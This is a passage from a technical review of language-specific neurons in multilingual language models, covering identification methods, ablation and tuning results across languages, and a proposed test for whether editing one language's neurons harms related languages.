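where R is the neuron's relevance on each text, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close to the mean and a few are extreme. A neuron with almost no relevance on most Vietnamese texts but a great deal on a few would therefore have high kurtosis in Vietnamese. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others, then tests them by setting them to zero.

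These are LLaMA-2 7B's scores on multiple-choice exams, in percent:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random, as many as the Vietnamese set | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |

Le and Li call the neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", and the Vietnamese results fit that description. Intervening on the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 14.9 points and the English score by 10.6, while intervening on random neurons lowered both far less.

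The other rows fit this pattern less well. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8 points and the Chinese score by only 1.6. Removing the English neurons lowered the English score by the most points, but guessing would score about 25% on these exams, and English started further above that level than Chinese or Vietnamese did. English lost about half of its margin over guessing, while Chinese lost about 70% and Vietnamese about 75%.

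Le and Li also switched off the same neurons in the chat version of the model and had GPT-4o grade its answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Without the English neurons, the Vietnamese grade fell from 7.0 to 3.2, while the English grade fell from 8.0 to 5.9. Without the Vietnamese neurons, the Vietnamese grade fell only to 4.9. Vietnamese writing evidently depends heavily on neurons that CRANE labels English. Either the model works partly through English, or the English set contains many neurons that the model needs for every language. In both cases, editing the English neurons would be risky.

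### Separating languages by the values of a neuron

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gets much cleaner results by comparing the whole spread of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. If pₖ(v) is the density of activation value v on text in language k, then

overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the neuron's activations have the same distribution in both languages and 0 if the neuron never takes the same values in both. Suppose a neuron's activation is low on 70% of Vietnamese tokens, medium on 20% and high on 10%, and that the shares for French tokens are 10%, 30% and 60%. Adding the smaller share in each range gives 10% + 20% + 10% = 40%, an overlap of 0.4.

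The method then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It assigns the neuron to the smaller group if this overlap is low enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cutoff was 0.40, and 1% of neurons met it.

For example, a neuron might have an overlap of 0.8 between Chinese and Japanese, and at most 0.35 between either of them and any of the other five languages. The method would not put Chinese in a group by itself, because the overlap between the groups would be 0.8. Grouping Chinese with Japanese lowers that overlap to 0.35, so the method counts the neuron as one for both languages.

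The researchers replaced each language-specific neuron's activation with its average in the other languages and measured how much −log P per token rose. Across seven languages, the rise averaged 1.20 in the language whose neurons they changed and 0.006 in the others. Changing the same number of random neurons in the same layers by equally large amounts raised −log P per token by only 0.013, so the damage came from the choice of neurons and not from the size of the change.

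The paper's headline result is that its method does up to 4.9 times more damage per neuron than LAPE in the intended language, while the total damage is about twice LAPE's. The per-neuron ratio is larger because the new method selected fewer neurons and because it found English neurons that matter, whereas LAPE's 61 English neurons had almost no effect. Excluding English, the per-neuron ratio is about 3.6.

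The damage was also selective in mathematics. On MGSM, replacing a language's neurons lowered that language's score by an average of 9.4 points and the other languages' scores by 0.2. For LAPE neurons, the losses were 7.0 and 0.9 points. On the Belebele reading test, the other languages' scores did not fall on average, although individual languages lost up to 2.4 points.

Chinese is the exception. Llama had only 27 neurons specific to Chinese alone, compared with 376 that Chinese shared with at least one other language. Replacing the 27 had almost no effect. Replacing 232 neurons specific to Chinese and Japanese together raised −log P by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese, which the researchers attribute to the characters the two languages share. Changing Llama's Chinese through neurons of this kind will almost certainly change its Japanese too. The researchers found the same pattern in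 the 70-billion-parameter Llama and in Aya 23 8B.

French and Spanish were easier to separate, with 780 neurons for French alone, 616 for Spanish alone and 129 for the pair. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, removing the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as removing the French ones did. A stricter choice of neurons can apparently avoid much of that harm, though the two experiments used different models and measures. However, the most exclusive neurons may not be useful to train. A neuron could be exclusive to French because it handles French spelling, and training it might not improve mathematical reasoning in French.

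### Information that can be read but not removed

*Decodable but Not Detachable*, by Armstrong and colleagues, examines school subjects rather than languages. A classifier trained on a model's activations identified the subject area of a question more than 85% of the time. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models studied had more than 60% of its activity in any one of four subject areas, and removing the neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one subject did not clearly affect that subject more than the others.

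The researchers took the 2% of neurons most strongly associated with English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code, and zeroed one group at a time. After subtracting the effect of zeroing random neurons, −log P per token rose by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 in the matching language and changed by less than 0.1 in the others. In Mistral 7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised it by 8.58 on Chinese text and 0.013 on English text. The researchers suggest that separate neurons form when training texts use different tokens, as Chinese and English do but biology and physics questions in English mostly do not. If so, languages with a common script and vocabulary should be harder to separate. The experiment couldn't test this because it included no closely related pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

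Testing only how well a model predicts English text can also miss harm to its reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B solved 19.3% of 150 English word problems after Armstrong and colleagues removed its Chinese neurons, compared with 29.3% after they removed random neurons. They suggest that Llama learned some of its mathematics from Chinese text. But the difference is only 15 problems, and the other two models changed by about one point, so it may be partly chance.

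Martins and Dunn's classifier identified about 200 languages from the vectors at every layer. As with school subjects, being able to identify a language from the vectors doesn't imply that it has separate neurons. Martins and Dunn removed no neurons, so their finding doesn't show that an editor could change one language in any layer without damaging others.

### Why training can do different damage

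Removing a neuron and training it are different changes, so the harm from one is a poor guide to the harm from the other. On a given token, neuron j adds aⱼdⱼ, its activation times its output vector. With primes for the values after training:

change from removing the neuron = −aⱼdⱼ

change from training it = aⱼ′dⱼ′ − aⱼdⱼ

If a Latvian neuron has an activation of zero on a French word, removing it doesn't affect that word. But training also changes the gate and up weights that determine when the neuron responds, so its activation on the same word might become 0.4. The neuron would then add 0.4dⱼ′ where it used to add nothing, and no deactivation test on the original model could have revealed this.

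Removing a neuron can also affect another language much more than training it does. If the neuron's activation on the French word is 2, removing it takes away 2dⱼ, which may be a serious loss. If training leaves the activation unchanged and lengthens dⱼ by 1%, the change is only 0.02dⱼ. Training can also improve a neuron that several languages use, which may be why English performance improved when Zhao and colleagues tuned neurons for other languages.

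The effect of disabling the same neurons can depend on the method used. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested two methods on 188 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the neurons to zero raised −log P on English text by 0.011, while setting them to their average activation in other languages raised it by 1.466. Most of these neurons have slightly negative activations on English text, so zero is close to their normal value.

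Knowing that two languages use the same neurons isn't enough to predict damage either. The translation models in *One Model to Translate Them All?* used their neurons in nearly identical proportions after training on different languages. But the final layers of the models translating from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu represented sentences very differently while generating the translations. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, each model averaged between 0.10 and 0.25 with the other three, compared with above 0.95 on the English source text.

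The researchers then combined the four models by adding together their changes to the original weights. The separate models scored 12.6 to 29.2 BLEU in their own languages, but the simplest combination averaged 2.4, almost the same as the original model's 2.3. The four rounds of training had changed largely the same neurons in incompatible ways. Whether tuning Latvian neurons harms Lithuanian therefore depends on the direction of the changes as well as on how many neurons the languages share. The only way to find out is to test the trained model in Lithuanian.

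### What the training studies checked

The table covers studies in which researchers trained selected parts of a model and reported gains. Each row lists the languages they checked for side effects.

| Study and parts trained | Languages trained | Languages checked for harm | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, PLND neurons | Nine, one per model | English | All non-target languages |
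| Kim and colleagues, Korean neurons | Korean, with solutions partly in English | English, on general knowledge and science | English mathematics and all non-target languages |
| Gurgurov and colleagues, LAPE neurons | Twelve, one per model | English | The other eleven and all other non-target languages |
| Fan and colleagues, early layers | Nine, with translations into English | English and the same nine | Languages outside the training data |
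| Sun and colleagues, attention heads | Japanese and six others, one per model | Seven other languages for each model | Languages outside these eight |
| Zhang and colleagues, safety neurons | English and several others together | Five, as an average | Separate scores by language, and the rate of needless refusals |
| Miao and colleagues, safety pathways | English and several others together | Several, mostly as averages | Refusals of harmless but dangerous-looking requests outside English |
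| Xie and colleagues, Safety Kernel | Several together | Several, as averages | Needless refusals |

The three studies that tuned neurons for a single language (the first three rows) checked only English for damage. English is the language least likely to be harmed by a Latvian or Korean edit, because it has the most training text and is only distantly related to most of the target languages. Sun and colleagues came closest to a full check and found gains in every other language on the questions they trained for. But they trained attention heads, so their result doesn't show whether tuning neurons would damage other languages.

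Steering results give some reason for concern, since amplifying the wrong language's neurons lowered commonsense scores by several points. In a tuned model, similar losses would affect every conversation.

### A test that could settle the question

Suppose a team tunes a model's Latvian neurons and then tests five other languages. Estonian and Polish each gain 2 points, Finnish and French each gain 1, and Lithuanian loses 6. The average change is

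(2 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 6) / 5 = 0

The team could truthfully report no loss on average, even though the model has become clearly worse for Lithuanian speakers.

Something similar happened in the translation experiments. These are BLEU scores for translation into English, before and after *One Model to Translate Them All?* trained copies of the model on one source language each:

| Trained on | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Average |
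|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Hindi | 37.8 | 17.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 14.7 |
| Telugu | 19.0 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 31.8 | 15.7 |

Training on Hindi raised the average score by nearly four points but cut Tamil's score by more than three-quarters. Bengali, which is related to Hindi, improved. But training on Telugu, which is related to Tamil, hurt Tamil even more than training on Hindi did. Related languages can evidently gain or lose, so researchers can't assume that either related or distant languages are safe.

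A convincing test would score every language the model supports before and after the edit, and report each change separately. It needs to include the languages that have most in common with the target, such as Portuguese for a Spanish edit, Urdu for a Hindi edit, and Japanese for a Chinese edit, since Japanese uses many Chinese characters even though the two languages are unrelated. The test should include written solutions as well as multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to a model's writing. An automatic language identifier should check that each answer is in the language of the question, because a model could keep its Lithuanian mathematics score after switching to writing its solutions in Latvian.

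The team also has to decide beforehand how large a loss it needs to rule out, because no test can establish a change of exactly zero. Suppose the limit is 2 points and the edit changes whether the model is right on 20% of the questions, with gains and losses balancing out. The standard error of the difference is roughly

√(number of changed results) / number of questions

For the 250 problems in MGSM, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √50 / 250, or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±5.5 points. A result of "no change" would therefore be compatible with a loss of 5 points. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would take about 1,900 problems per language.

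That calculation covers only the chance variation from which questions are in the test. A second training run could also produce a different model, so the team should repeat the tuning several times with new random seeds and new samples of text. Repeating it also helps separate real losses from false alarms. With 40 languages and a 95% margin, about one would appear to get significantly worse by chance even if the edit did nothing, but if the Lithuanian score falls in every run, the loss is probably real.

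The random-neuron control helps explain any drop in Lithuanian performance. If training random neurons from the same layers causes an equally large drop, the cause is probably the Latvian text or the amount of training. If performance drops only after tuning the Latvian neurons, the most likely cause is the change to neurons that the two languages share. It would also be useful to train the neurons of a distant language, such as Georgian, on the Latvian text, because those neurons are also language-specific but should overlap less with the Lithuanian ones.

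Part of this test would need no new training. Gurgurov and colleagues released their tuned models and already have translation and topic tests in all twelve languages. Running each model on the other eleven languages would fill in 132 missing combinations for every base model. This wouldn't supply the repeated runs, but it would give a first measurement of, for example, how tuning for Latvian affects Lithuanian.
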